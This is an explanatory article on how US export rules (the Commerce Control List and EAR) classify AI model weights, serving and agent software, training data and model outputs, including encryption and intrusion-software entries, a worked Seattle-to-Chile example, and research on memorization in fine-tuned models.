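# How AI model weights and other AI components are classified under the US Commerce Control List

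## What the Commerce Control List is and which parts of an AI system it can reach

The Commerce Control List (CCL) is the US government's list of commercial and dual-use items whose export it may restrict. Dual-use items, such as many machine tools, lasers, chemicals and computer chips, have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the list and gives each entry a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter finds the entry that describes the item and uses its code to help determine whether the shipment needs a license. Much of this scheme dates from 1996, long before large AI models existed, and AI systems fit it awkwardly. They consist of hardware and files, and a company can send the files abroad separately or keep them all in the US and let foreign customers use the system over the internet.

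### The law behind the list

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, enacted that August as part of the annual defense authorization act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the act as the basis for the agency's main powers, which are to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. Congress also wanted to preserve the US lead in technology, which is not always the same as protecting national security. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contained its first controls on AI models, quotes both the act's concern for technological leadership and its instruction to aim controls at core technologies that could pose a serious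 threat.

BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which fill parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The CCL is a supplement to part 774. Other parts define what an export is, which destinations need a license for which items, and which recipients and uses are restricted. The State Department controls most weapons separately, under its International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

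The Commerce Control List applies only to items that are "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over them. Part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made items that contain controlled US content or come from US technology. It excludes published information and software, the results of fundamental research, and the contents of open patents. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing permission for export. For example, an office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its owner can ship it almost anywhere without asking BIS.

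EAR99 covers every item that is subject to the EAR but that no entry on the CCL describes. An EAR99 item can still need a license if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or is meant for a forbidden use. BIS also has a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, for items that it wants to control while it decides between a permanent entry and EAR99.

### How to read an ECCN

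The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the classification code in part 738, *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. Two codes come up often in connection with AI: 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, and 4E091, which was written for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Character | What it marks | In 3A090 | In 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
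| First digit | One of ten categories, from 0 (nuclear and miscellaneous) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion) | 3, electronics | 4, computers |
| Letter | One of five product groups | A, equipment, assemblies and components | E, technology |
| Second digit | The leading reason for control | 0, national security | 0, national security |
| Third digit | Helps separate controls shared with other countries from purely US ones | 9 | 9 |
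| Last digit | A running number | 0 | 1 |

The remaining product groups are B for test and production equipment, C for materials and D for software. The EAR defines "technology" narrowly, as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS chose to classify model weights as technology, under E, rather than as software, under D.

The digits are a less precise guide. BIS recognizes fourteen reasons for control, from anti-terrorism to short supply. An entry can rest on several of them, but its number reflects only the one that ranks highest in BIS's order of precedence. The number can be misleading, as with 4E091, which fell in the national security band although BIS set out its license requirement in the EAR's section on regional stability. The middle digit 9 also takes some interpretation. BIS gives 2A290 as an example of a control that the United States imposes alone, and 3A090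 and 4E091 seem to follow the same pattern, but part 738 does not discuss either.

So an exporter has to read the entry itself. Each entry has a heading that describes the items, sections on license requirements and license exceptions, and a detailed list of the items. Lower-case letters after the code refer to items in that list. For instance, 3A090.c is high-bandwidth memory, a component that sits beside AI chips. The suffix .z marks products that fall under some other entry but contain advanced chips, so a piece of networking equipment can be 5A992.z.

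### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file to Toronto counts. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) happens when an item stays inside one foreign country but its end user or end use changes. For example, if a data center in Malaysia sells its chips to the company next door, BIS may regulate the sale even though the chips never leave the country.

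If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can occur through a conversation or by letting a visitor read a screen. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and has no protected status such as asylum.

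The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and a person cannot easily read. The choice between group D (software) and group E (technology) can therefore affect whether sharing weights within the United States counts as an export. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco can be an export if they are technology, but not if they are object code.

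Sending or storing unclassified software and technology abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in a Country Group D:5 country. That group contains the countries under US arms embargo, including China. The exclusion clearly helps with backups and data in transit, but it is less clear that it helps a company whose foreign server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

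### Classification is one question, the license another

An item's classification identifies what it is. Whether a particular transaction needs a license depends on that classification and on the destination, the recipient and the use. People often conflate classification with the license requirement, as when they ask "is this model export-controlled?", and much of the confusion about AI and export law starts there.

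Part 738 gives a hypothetical example in which an exporter wants to send Chad an item worth $10,000 that falls under entry 2A000.a. The entry lists national security, anti-terrorism and nuclear nonproliferation as reasons for control, but the last applies only to items under paragraph .b. The Commerce Country Chart, which lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so it doesn't cover the item. Another exception, for shipments to a favored group of countries, might apply, but the exporter has to check its conditions.

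If the chart had shown no X, the exporter would still have had to check the prohibitions that do not depend on the chart, such as those on particular recipients and uses. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without changing the list. The June 2026 license order on Anthropic's AI models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was such a letter.

A chip's license requirements can change while its classification stays the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thought the risk of diversion was too high. A 3A090 chip going to Brazil kept that classification, but the seller now needed a license unless the chip was for a US-headquartered company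 and whoever exported or transferred it reported to BIS.

Under the same rule, a seller also needs a license anywhere in the world if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, added up across the site or linked sites.

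The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change a third thing, how it decides license applications, without changing the other two. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review policy for certain semiconductors. The rule amended parts 742, 744 and 748 but not part 774, which contains the list.

### The parts of an AI system

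Classification starts with identifying "the item", and an AI system has several candidates. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how they fit together in its 2025 rule. Developers design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that the model will perform, and write it as code. At that stage the model's outputs are close to meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding large amounts of data through it while an optimization algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

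BIS singled out the weights because architectures and supporting code are often already public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them, which may be much easier than training a new set of weights. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model without paying to train it. This argument seems sound for a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights private, but it is much weaker for a model whose developer has published them.

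Architecture and code can be shared as a written description, source code or a compiled program, and the EAR do not treat these three forms alike. Most training data is text, images and code unrelated to anything on the CCL, and information that does not meet the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. However, a data set of manufacturing specifications for jet engine parts could be controlled as technology.

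A fine-tuned model is one that has had further training for a particular use. It has its own weights, which may differ only slightly from the original's, and someone other than the original developer may have made it, possibly in another country. The list was not designed to settle whether such a model is a new item or a new form of the old one, though BIS did address the question for 4E091. The text of that entry included foreign-made models that had been fine-tuned or quantized. Quantizing a model means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it takes up less memory.

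Orchestration software is the code that connects the model to tools, databases and other models and coordinates them. It contains no weights. A company can sell it separately, and a buyer can usually use it with a different model.

The last candidate is access over a network, which gives the customer no part of the system. A user in another country types a request, a server in Virginia runs the model, and only the answer leaves the country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that in 2014. It took a similar position on hosted software, concluding that a company exports nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its US server, so long as they cannot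 download the program and do not receive code, a software license key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's position without abandoning it. The rule regulates the supply of chips to data centers that rent out computing power, which is a different transaction from answering a foreign customer's questions with a model in Virginia.

Deals differ in which of these parts the developer sends abroad. A developer that installs its model in a foreign customer's data center sends the weights and the code to run them, but probably no training data. A developer that sells remote access to a model it runs in the United States sends none of the three. Only the first developer's customer has received an export, though both customers may get the same answers from the same model.

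### The position in December 2026

For hardware, 3A090 covers advanced chips, 4A090 covers computers built around them, and the .z paragraphs cover other products that contain such chips. Model weights had their own entry, 4E091, from January 2025, but BIS never enforced it, and the rule of November 19, 2026 formally rescinded the framework it belonged to. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. No entry for AI models appears to have been added since July 2026. Weights that are subject to the EAR are therefore EAR99 unless another entry describes them. They can still require a license because of the destination, the recipient, the use or a letter from BIS.

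The newest rules use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the older term will find little. The change comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), published on September 29. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives SI the meaning that US law already gives AI, exempts old rules, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found that existing legal definitions are unchanged for now. An "advanced SI chip" in a BIS notice is therefore an AI chip, and the phrase does not imply a machine that outthinks people, the usual meaning of "superintelligence" in writing on AI. Older parts of the EAR still use "AI", and they also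 contain an unrelated "SI" that has long stood for "Significant Items", one of the fourteen reasons for control.

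## How model weights and the software around them are classified

Weights have no entry of their own, but they are not automatically EAR99. Other entries cover encryption, hacking tools and chip design, and an AI product can fall under any of them. An exporter has to rule these out in the order given in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*. The exporter classifies each item separately, so a model's weights can have a different classification from the program that runs them.

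### The order of review

Before checking the CCL, an exporter checks the State Department's US Munitions List. If that list describes the item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the item is a defense article and the exporter does not need to check the CCL. A model that drafts contracts is clearly not on the list. But the list also covers technical data directly related to a defense article, as BIS noted in 2021 when it added controls on cybersecurity items. A contractor that trains a model to steer a particular missile should therefore expect to deal with the State Department.

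Next, the item has to be subject to the EAR. Unpublished weights on a server in Virginia almost certainly are.

The exporter then uses the item's general characteristics to pick a category and a product group. This is harder for a model than for a laser. A model trained to design jet engines could go under computers (category 4) because it is an AI model, or under aerospace and propulsion (category 9) because of its subject. BIS chose category 4 for the one entry it wrote for weights, but that entry covered models by the amount of computation used in training, regardless of subject.

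Two families of entries on the CCL, both for items that the State Department used to control, take precedence over any other entry that also fits. The "600 series" covers military items, and the entries numbered 9x515 cover spacecraft and some radiation-hardened electronics. The exporter checks the specific paragraphs of these entries first and then their catch-all paragraphs, which usually end in .x and cover unnamed parts and accessories. If none of these applies, the exporter goes through the ordinary entries from the beginning of the product group. If no entry fits, the item is EAR99.

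### What "specially designed" means

Many entries cover only items that are "specially designed" for some purpose. The EAR defines this phrase with a two-part test, which BIS calls "catch and release." According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), exporters should apply the test only when the entry uses the phrase.

Under BIS's definition, an item can meet the test in two ways. The first is if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. The second is much wider, although it applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. It covers any of these that are for use in or with an item described on the CCL or the munitions list. Read literally, it would cover a simple logging tool written for a controlled server.

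The release half of the test then excludes many of these items. It releases screws and other fasteners regardless of what they hold together, and an earlier government ruling can also release an item. The most useful release for software vendors covers software with the same function and performance as software used with a product that is in production and is either EAR99 or subject only to anti-terrorism controls. The developer's original purpose does not matter. In BIS's example, a manufacturer that reshapes a civilian aircraft fuel pump only to fit it into a military aircraft can still use the release, but one that also changes the pump's performance cannot.

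An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. It should usually qualify if companies also run it on ordinary office computers, but a version rewritten to make better use of a controlled supercomputer might not.

The releases do not apply to technology. For anything other than parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, BIS applies only the first, narrower catch. An entry that uses "specially designed" therefore catches more weights if they are software than if they are technology, but only weights that are software can be released.

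### Self-classification, BIS rulings and advisory opinions

Exporters normally classify their own items. An engineer compares the product's specifications with the control list's entries, and the company keeps a record of the reasoning. This is quick and cheap, but the company bears the whole risk of picking the wrong entry.

A company that wants more certainty can send BIS a classification request under § 748.3 of the EAR. BIS normally accepts up to six items per request. The company must supply technical documents and either propose a classification or explain why it could not. BIS replies with an ECCN, down to the paragraph where appropriate, or with EAR99, and assigns the ruling a tracking number (CCATS). BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets deadlines of 14 days for classification requests and 30 days for advisory opinions.

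A ruling helps the company defend its classification if BIS later disputes it. The ruling covers only the item in the request, so a developer that substantially changes its model afterwards cannot safely rely on it. It also doesn't settle whether the item is subject to the EAR. A company with an EAR99 ruling could still learn that the State Department considers its product a defense article. BIS's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) amended the regulations to make this limit clear. Section 750.2 is somewhat confusing on this point because it lists "whether or not the item is subject to" the EAR among the information in BIS's reply, but the explicit disclaimer in § 748.3 is the safer guide. The company has to ask the State Department for a formal decision on whether the munitions list applies, as BIS (1996) explains in § 734.6.

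BIS issues advisory opinions on other kinds of questions, such as how to interpret a rule or whether a sale to a certain customer needs a license. BIS may say in an opinion that it would probably grant a license, but it is not obliged to grant one. An opinion also does not rule out another agency's jurisdiction.

BIS's opinions on cloud computing show the limits of this protection. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies across the industry have relied on three of them, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote access to software is not an export. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, but they did not stop the Commerce Department from sending Anthropic a letter, whether lawful or not, that treated remote access to two of the company's models as a release.

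A company can also file a special request asking BIS to confirm that an item is not "specially designed" when the test covers the item but arguably should not. The company must show that its product differs only trivially from one that would qualify for the ordinary-production release. The Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree before BIS can confirm this.

The 2025 rule added a procedure for AI developers to ask BIS to confirm that a model was not advanced enough for 4E091. The procedure lost its purpose when BIS removed that entry in November 2026. BIS does not appear to have published a ruling on how to classify an AI model that has no dedicated entry. Private rulings may exist, because BIS sends its replies to the companies that ask, but other developers have only the definitions to work from.

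### Are weights technology, software or neither?

In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called AI models "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations", but later in the rule it explained its control on weights under a heading about technology controls. Both statements can be right, because a model consists of code and weights. BIS may have regarded the whole as software and the weights alone as technology, though weights don't fit easily into either category.

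The EAR define software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as a "sequence of instructions" that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into a form it can execute. A typical weights file is a long list of numbers, and the instructions to multiply and add them are in the code that loads the file. On a literal reading, then, the weights are data that a program uses. But some file formats also store the model's sequence of operations, and a file of that kind looks much more like a program.

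One passage in the CCL, however, supports classifying weights as software. BIS notes under 5D002, the entry for encryption software, that it controls such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". The same description suits weights, since people want them to run on a computer and rarely read them to learn something. If function determines classification, weights have more in common with encryption software than with a blueprint.

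The case for classifying weights as technology rests on the definition in the EAR, which the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) reproduces on its *Technology Definitions* page. The definition covers information necessary for activities such as the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item, and weights are necessary for using a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are "the actual technology item itself". A footnote in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to weights is "probably" a release of technology, but it cites Rozenshtein for this, so it adds little independent support.

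Mayer Brown raises a difficulty with this view. Information is technology only in relation to something else that it helps people develop, produce or use, and the June 2026 letter did not name any such thing for Anthropic's models. A developer could answer that weights are needed to use the model itself. That would satisfy the definition, but it would not by itself put the weights on the CCL. The general rule for technology, given in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, controls only technology "required" for items on the list. No entry describes an ordinary AI model as software, so the weights needed to run one are technology for an unlisted program and remain EAR99.

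The EAR use both "necessary" and "required", at different stages, although Mayer Brown also writes that they use "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Information counts as technology only if it is necessary for an item, and the general rule controls it only if it also passes the stricter "required" test. Entry 4E091 avoided the second stage by naming weights directly. Now that it is gone, anyone who believes that the CCL controls a particular set of weights has to name a listed item and show how the weights are connected to it.

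A note to the definition of technology says that technology can take the form of "models", along with blueprints, drawings, formulae and tables. This does not settle whether model weights are technology, because information in any of these forms still has to be necessary for some item. Mayer Brown also argues that the word does not refer to AI models, because it was there by 1996, well before they existed. Researchers were already training small neural networks by then, but the other words in the list do suggest that the drafters meant engineering models.

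If weights are neither software nor technology, they may fall outside the EAR, because the regulations cover only commodities, software and technology. Under this reading, BIS could regulate the fairly ordinary program that runs a model but not the weights that took months to train. BIS rejected this reading in 2025 and would surely do so again, so a company that relied on it would be taking a large risk.

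Technology seems the best of the three answers, mainly because BIS has used that label and has published nothing that contradicts it. The choice now makes little difference for most models, since weights that no entry describes are EAR99 under either label. It would matter again if BIS added a new entry or required a license by letter, because the deemed export rule covers technology but not object code. BIS evidently anticipated this in 2025, when it exempted many foreign employees from the license requirement for weights, an exemption it would hardly have needed if it had treated weights as object code.

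### Encryption in the software that runs a model

The software around a model fits the CCL better than the weights do, and it is most likely to get an ECCN because of its encryption rather than anything specific to AI. Almost every program that sends data over the internet encrypts it. ECCN 5A002 covers equipment that uses encryption to keep data confidential, and 5D002 covers software that performs the same functions.

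The technical thresholds are low. In the version BIS printed in January 2025, a symmetric algorithm, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, meets the test if its key is longer than 56 bits. Ordinary web encryption uses keys of 128 or 256 bits. The entry also covers common public-key methods above certain sizes and newer ones meant to resist quantum computers. Encryption used only for purposes such as authentication or digital signatures does not count, so a program that only checks the signature on a weights file for signs of tampering would not meet the test.

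A serving program loads the weights, runs the model and answers users' requests. If it encrypts those exchanges itself, it probably falls under 5D002, because that entry covers products whose main function is processing information. BIS is more lenient with products that have some other main function. Its example is an exercise bike with a built-in web browser, which stays outside 5A002 because browsing is not the bike's main function and the browser would not come under the encryption entries if sold alone. That argument would be hard to make for a serving program, whose whole job is to process information.

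Mass-market software moves from 5D002 to 5D992.c once the exporter or BIS classifies it under § 740.17 of the EAR. This removes the national security and encryption controls and generally leaves only the anti-terrorism control. Roughly, a product qualifies if it is on general sale to the public, users can install it without much help from the supplier, and they cannot easily change its encryption. A downloadable chat application could meet these conditions, but a serving program that the vendor's engineers spend a month fitting to one bank's systems probably could not.

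Even under 5D002, an exporter often does not need to apply for a license, because License Exception ENC allows many exports of encryption products. Some of these exports require a classification request first, and the reviewers of these requests include an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based. For others, the company can classify the product itself, export it immediately, and include the exports in an annual report to BIS.

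Encrypting model weights before sending them abroad does not make them an encryption item, because the weights themselves do not encrypt anything. Many agent frameworks are open source, and publishing software can take it outside the EAR, though encryption code must meet special conditions.

### Hacking tools and chip design

The controls that BIS added in 2021 implement a 2013 decision, amended in 2017, by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. They concern "intrusion software", roughly software that evades or defeats a device's defenses to take data from it or change how its programs run. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents.

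A general-purpose agent framework can run commands on a computer, which an attacker could misuse. That alone should not bring the framework under 4D004, because its developer did not design or modify it for attacks. A framework that automatically writes exploits, plants them on a target and controls the captured machines is much closer to what the entry covers, even if the vendor sells it for legitimate security testing.

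Whether weights are software or technology could matter here. If a company fine-tunes a model specifically to write working exploits and its weights are software, 4D004 might cover them, because the company has modified them to generate intrusion software. If the weights are technology, the question under 4E001.c would be whether they are "required" for developing intrusion software. Both entries are less likely to cover a general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits. Commerce did not rely on either entry in June 2026, although it was reportedly worried about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown, the two legal grounds in Commerce's letter were a statutory power over emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence uses.

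Entry 5A004 covers systems designed or modified to defeat encryption, for example by recovering keys or passwords, and 5D002 extends this to software. An agent system built to find secret keys could therefore be classified under 5D002, as could a program that protects them.

Under 3D001 and 4D001, the entries for chips and computers, BIS controls certain software for the development or production of listed items. A serving program that runs on an advanced chip only uses the chip, so these entries should not cover the program, even if its developers tuned it extensively for that chip. They could cover an agent system specially designed to lay out the circuits of advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS also added controls on software that can be used to design advanced computing chips, so the vendor of such a system would have to check several entries.

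### When one part decides the classification of the whole

Exporters apply the order of review to one item at a time, so the exporter of a bundle must first decide how many items it contains. Files that a customer can install, replace and use separately are usually best treated as separate items, even if they come in the same download. Each item keeps its own classification, and the exporter can ship the bundle only with whatever authorization each item needs.

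The classification changes when the parts become one product. If a vendor builds encryption into a serving program, the whole program is classified under 5D002 because it performs a function that entry describes, even if encryption accounts for one percent of its code. Military entries have a similar effect because of their place in the order of review.

The exercise bike shows that a listed function does not always decide how the whole product is classified. Under a BIS test for hardware, a computer inside a larger machine can take the machine's classification if the machine needs it to operate and it is not a "principal element", which BIS defines as one worth more than 35 percent of the whole system. This test would be a poor guide to AI software, because the weights might account for nearly all of a product's value while a free encryption library gives the product its ECCN.

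Classifying a product by its encryption could also hide a more sensitive component. A server with advanced AI chips and built-in encryption might look like an ordinary encryption product. BIS deals with this through the .z suffix, which brings in the license requirements for the chips. There is no equivalent for weights, so if a vendor built a powerful model into an encrypted program, the program's 5D002 classification would give no information about the model.

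### A worked example

A hypothetical firm in Seattle is selling an AI system to a shipping company in Chile. It plans to deliver the weights of a general-purpose model, an agent framework that works with the customer's databases, and a serving program that encrypts each connection with a 256-bit key. The firm has not published any of the three or designed any for military use, so they are not on the munitions list and are subject to the EAR.

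| Part | Likely classification | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | EAR99 | No entry has described them since BIS removed 4E091 | Fine-tuning the model to write exploits |
| Agent framework | EAR99 | It leaves encryption to the serving program and has no listed function | Adding its own encryption, or tools specially designed for attacks |
| Serving program | 5D002 | It processes information and encrypts it with a key longer than 56 bits | Meeting the mass-market conditions, which would make it 5D992.c |

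The firm can probably send the weights and the framework to Chile without a license if it finds no problem with the customer or the intended use. The serving program requires more checks because the national security control on 5D002 applies to almost every country. The firm has to determine whether License Exception ENC covers the sale and whether it must file a classification request first. If the program qualifies as a mass-market product, only the anti-terrorism control is likely to remain, which does not require a license for Chile.

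Packaging can also change which rules apply to the same weights. If the firm delivers three separate sets of files, the encryption rules affect only the serving program. If it compiles everything into one sealed application, BIS could reasonably treat the application as a single 5D002 item, and the firm would then need ENC or a license to send any of it.

If the firm is unsure about these classifications, it can submit all three parts to BIS in one request, which can cover up to six items. BIS would reply with the classification numbers but would not say whether the firm can sell to this particular customer. If a Chinese state-owned company turned out to control the shipping line, the three classifications would stay the same, but the firm would have to recheck the rules on recipients and uses. It could ask for an advisory opinion on how those rules apply.

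## When controlled technical data carries over into training sets, fine-tuned models and outputs

The Seattle firm's weights were probably EAR99 because nothing tied them to an item on the CCL. Training data can create such a tie. If a developer trains a model on a manufacturer's confidential process sheets, some of the information may end up in the weights and appear in the model's answers. Export law has fairly settled rules for the sheets but almost none for a model trained on them.

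### Sorting a training set

A training set has no classification of its own, so the exporter has to classify the documents in it. Published documents are not controlled, and they may make up nearly all of the training set for a model trained on public websites. The rest may include technology that the EAR control. It may also include "technical data", the equivalent term in the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for information about weapons and other defense articles.

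Under the EAR, most cases depend on whether the information is "required" for a listed item. The definition covers only the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry controls. Even information that a manufacturer could not do without may fall outside it.

BIS illustrates this with a product that the CCL controls if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Using production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at no more than 399 MHz, but adding D and E allows it to reach 400. Methods D and E are therefore required technology, and A, B and C are not, although the manufacturer uses all five. A training set with one document on each method would contain two controlled documents. If a developer removed those two, this entry would not restrict the export of the other three.

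Documents D and E stay controlled even if someone uses them to make a slower product. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, required technology remains controlled "even when applicable to a product controlled at a lower level." BIS's advisory opinion *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) confirms that the "required" test also applies to every technology entry on the CCL, including those that do not contain the word.

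The 400 MHz example is straightforward because it uses a numerical threshold, but some entries have none. The entry for military aircraft covers aircraft specially designed for military use. Under BIS's notes, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts as required, however insignificant. A developer therefore cannot clear a data set under such an entry by showing that the documents deal with minor details.

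BIS has never settled what "peculiarly responsible" means. It proposed a definition in 2015, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the list of new definitions in its 2016 final rule omits the phrase, and the current regulations still have no entry for it. The closest thing to an explanation is a note about garage door openers, written for the "specially designed" test. An opener sends a coded signal that could in principle set off explosives, but it isn't specially designed for that because its range and coding are ordinary. A device with a longer range and signals specific to blasting caps would be different, because it has a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the controlled function. By analogy, a general handbook of metallurgy probably isn't "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled properties of an alloy, even if every maker of controlled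 alloys owns a copy.

A data set can fall under the ITAR even if it contains no drawings, because control depends on the content rather than the file type. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns about data sets that reflect the performance of systems on the munitions list, encode targeting parameters, or include simulation results from controlled mission scenarios.

It is less clear whether preparing the data can change its status. In a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kolja Brockmann argues that raw data does little by itself, but that structuring and labeling it gradually builds in the developer's purpose. Arms producers often commission their own labeled sets, which makes it easier to tell whether the data is required for a particular system. But under a CCL note on spacecraft, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal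 regulations), temperatures, voltages and raw sensor readings from a spacecraft are not technology, and converting them into engineering units does not by itself bring them under control. Routine cleanup of a file should therefore not make it controlled, but adding an expert's notes on why a part failed might, because the notes are new information about the design.

Developers can also break the law before they train anything. *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a white paper by the law firm Steptoe, points out that companies often hire data labelers outside the United States and that their researchers come from many countries. Giving either group a controlled process sheet can be an export.

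### Whether fine-tuned weights inherit the control

A company may lawfully fine-tune a model on controlled documents and then want to send the weights abroad. No published rule establishes whether the weights take on the documents' classification. ECCN 4E091, the entry written for model weights, does not resolve this because it did not depend on what a model was trained on. Brockmann asks governments to explain when models count as "required" technology or "specially designed" software, which suggests that exporters in other countries face the same uncertainty.

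The argument that a model inherits the controls on its training data starts from the definition of technology, which covers information in any form, tangible or intangible. By this reasoning, a controlled blueprint stays controlled when someone compresses the file. Likewise, if a model has stored the contents of a controlled document and a user can extract them, sending someone the weights also sends them the document.

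Models store some of their training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as encoding particular training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Models pass this test for only part of their training data.

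The most relevant experiment, in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), tested models that write software before and after fine-tuning. The researchers retrieved 54.9 percent of the extractable data from the original training of one model, StarCoder2-15B, but only 23.5 percent after fine-tuning. Further training therefore seems to make some of the earlier data harder to extract. The fine-tuning data could also be extracted, more easily from smaller models than from larger ones. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a small model on its own design files may therefore face a greater risk of those files being extracted than if it used a larger one.

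Other experiments show that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text from its original training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) started with commercial models that reproduced very little text from copyrighted books. After the researchers fine-tuned them on one novelist's work, the models produced long verbatim passages from books by unrelated authors. Given only a plot summary, GPT-4o reproduced substantial parts of *Between the World and Me*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' original training, which probably included Woolf but not the machine-written stories.

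*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that such experiments measure what a model memorized in earlier training, not whether it leaks the data used to fine-tune it. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would leak a manufacturer's fine-tuning files. They matter more for the developer of a general-purpose model whose original training data accidentally included controlled documents, because a foreign customer who can fine-tune that model might recover text that the ordinary chat version would never produce.

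The usual argument that model weights do not inherit the controls on their training data is weak on its own, because it relies on weights being unreadable, and an encrypted blueprint is unreadable too. The argument is that weights are not readable information about anything, so nobody can learn to cast a turbine blade by looking at a few billion decimals.

 

A better version of the argument is that memorization is partial and unreliable. Decrypting a blueprint restores it exactly, whereas a model returns fragments mixed with invented material. Researchers can recognize the genuine fragments by comparing them with the originals, which a foreign engineer would not have. The "required" test also covers only the portion of the information that gets a manufacturer past the threshold. If only documents D and E contain that portion, a model that can reproduce documents A, B and C perfectly, but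 not D or E, would hold nothing that the entry controls.

Automatically extending the controls on training data to the model would also be unworkable for general models, since one controlled document among billions of pages would make the whole model controlled. Brockmann accepts that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

The most sensible reading is that weights should have the same classification as any document a recipient could extract from them with reasonable effort. A company can prove that a document is in the weights but can hardly prove that it isn't, because a new extraction method may succeed where the old ones failed. A company that has fine-tuned a model narrowly on controlled files should therefore treat the weights as controlled until BIS tells it otherwise. That much caution seems excessive for a general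 model with no known controlled documents in its training data.

### Answers as technology

A developer can keep its weights in Virginia and still send technical information abroad through the model's answers. BIS's opinions on hosted software do not protect the developer in this case, because they assume that the foreign user receives no controlled technology.

Writing about the June 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Rozenshtein argued that because the CCL has entries on hacking tools, the definition of technology "arguably sweeps in outputs from AI models." Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is itself an export. But an answer containing a controlled process could be one, just as an email containing it could. The answer would still have to pass the "required" test, as weights would.

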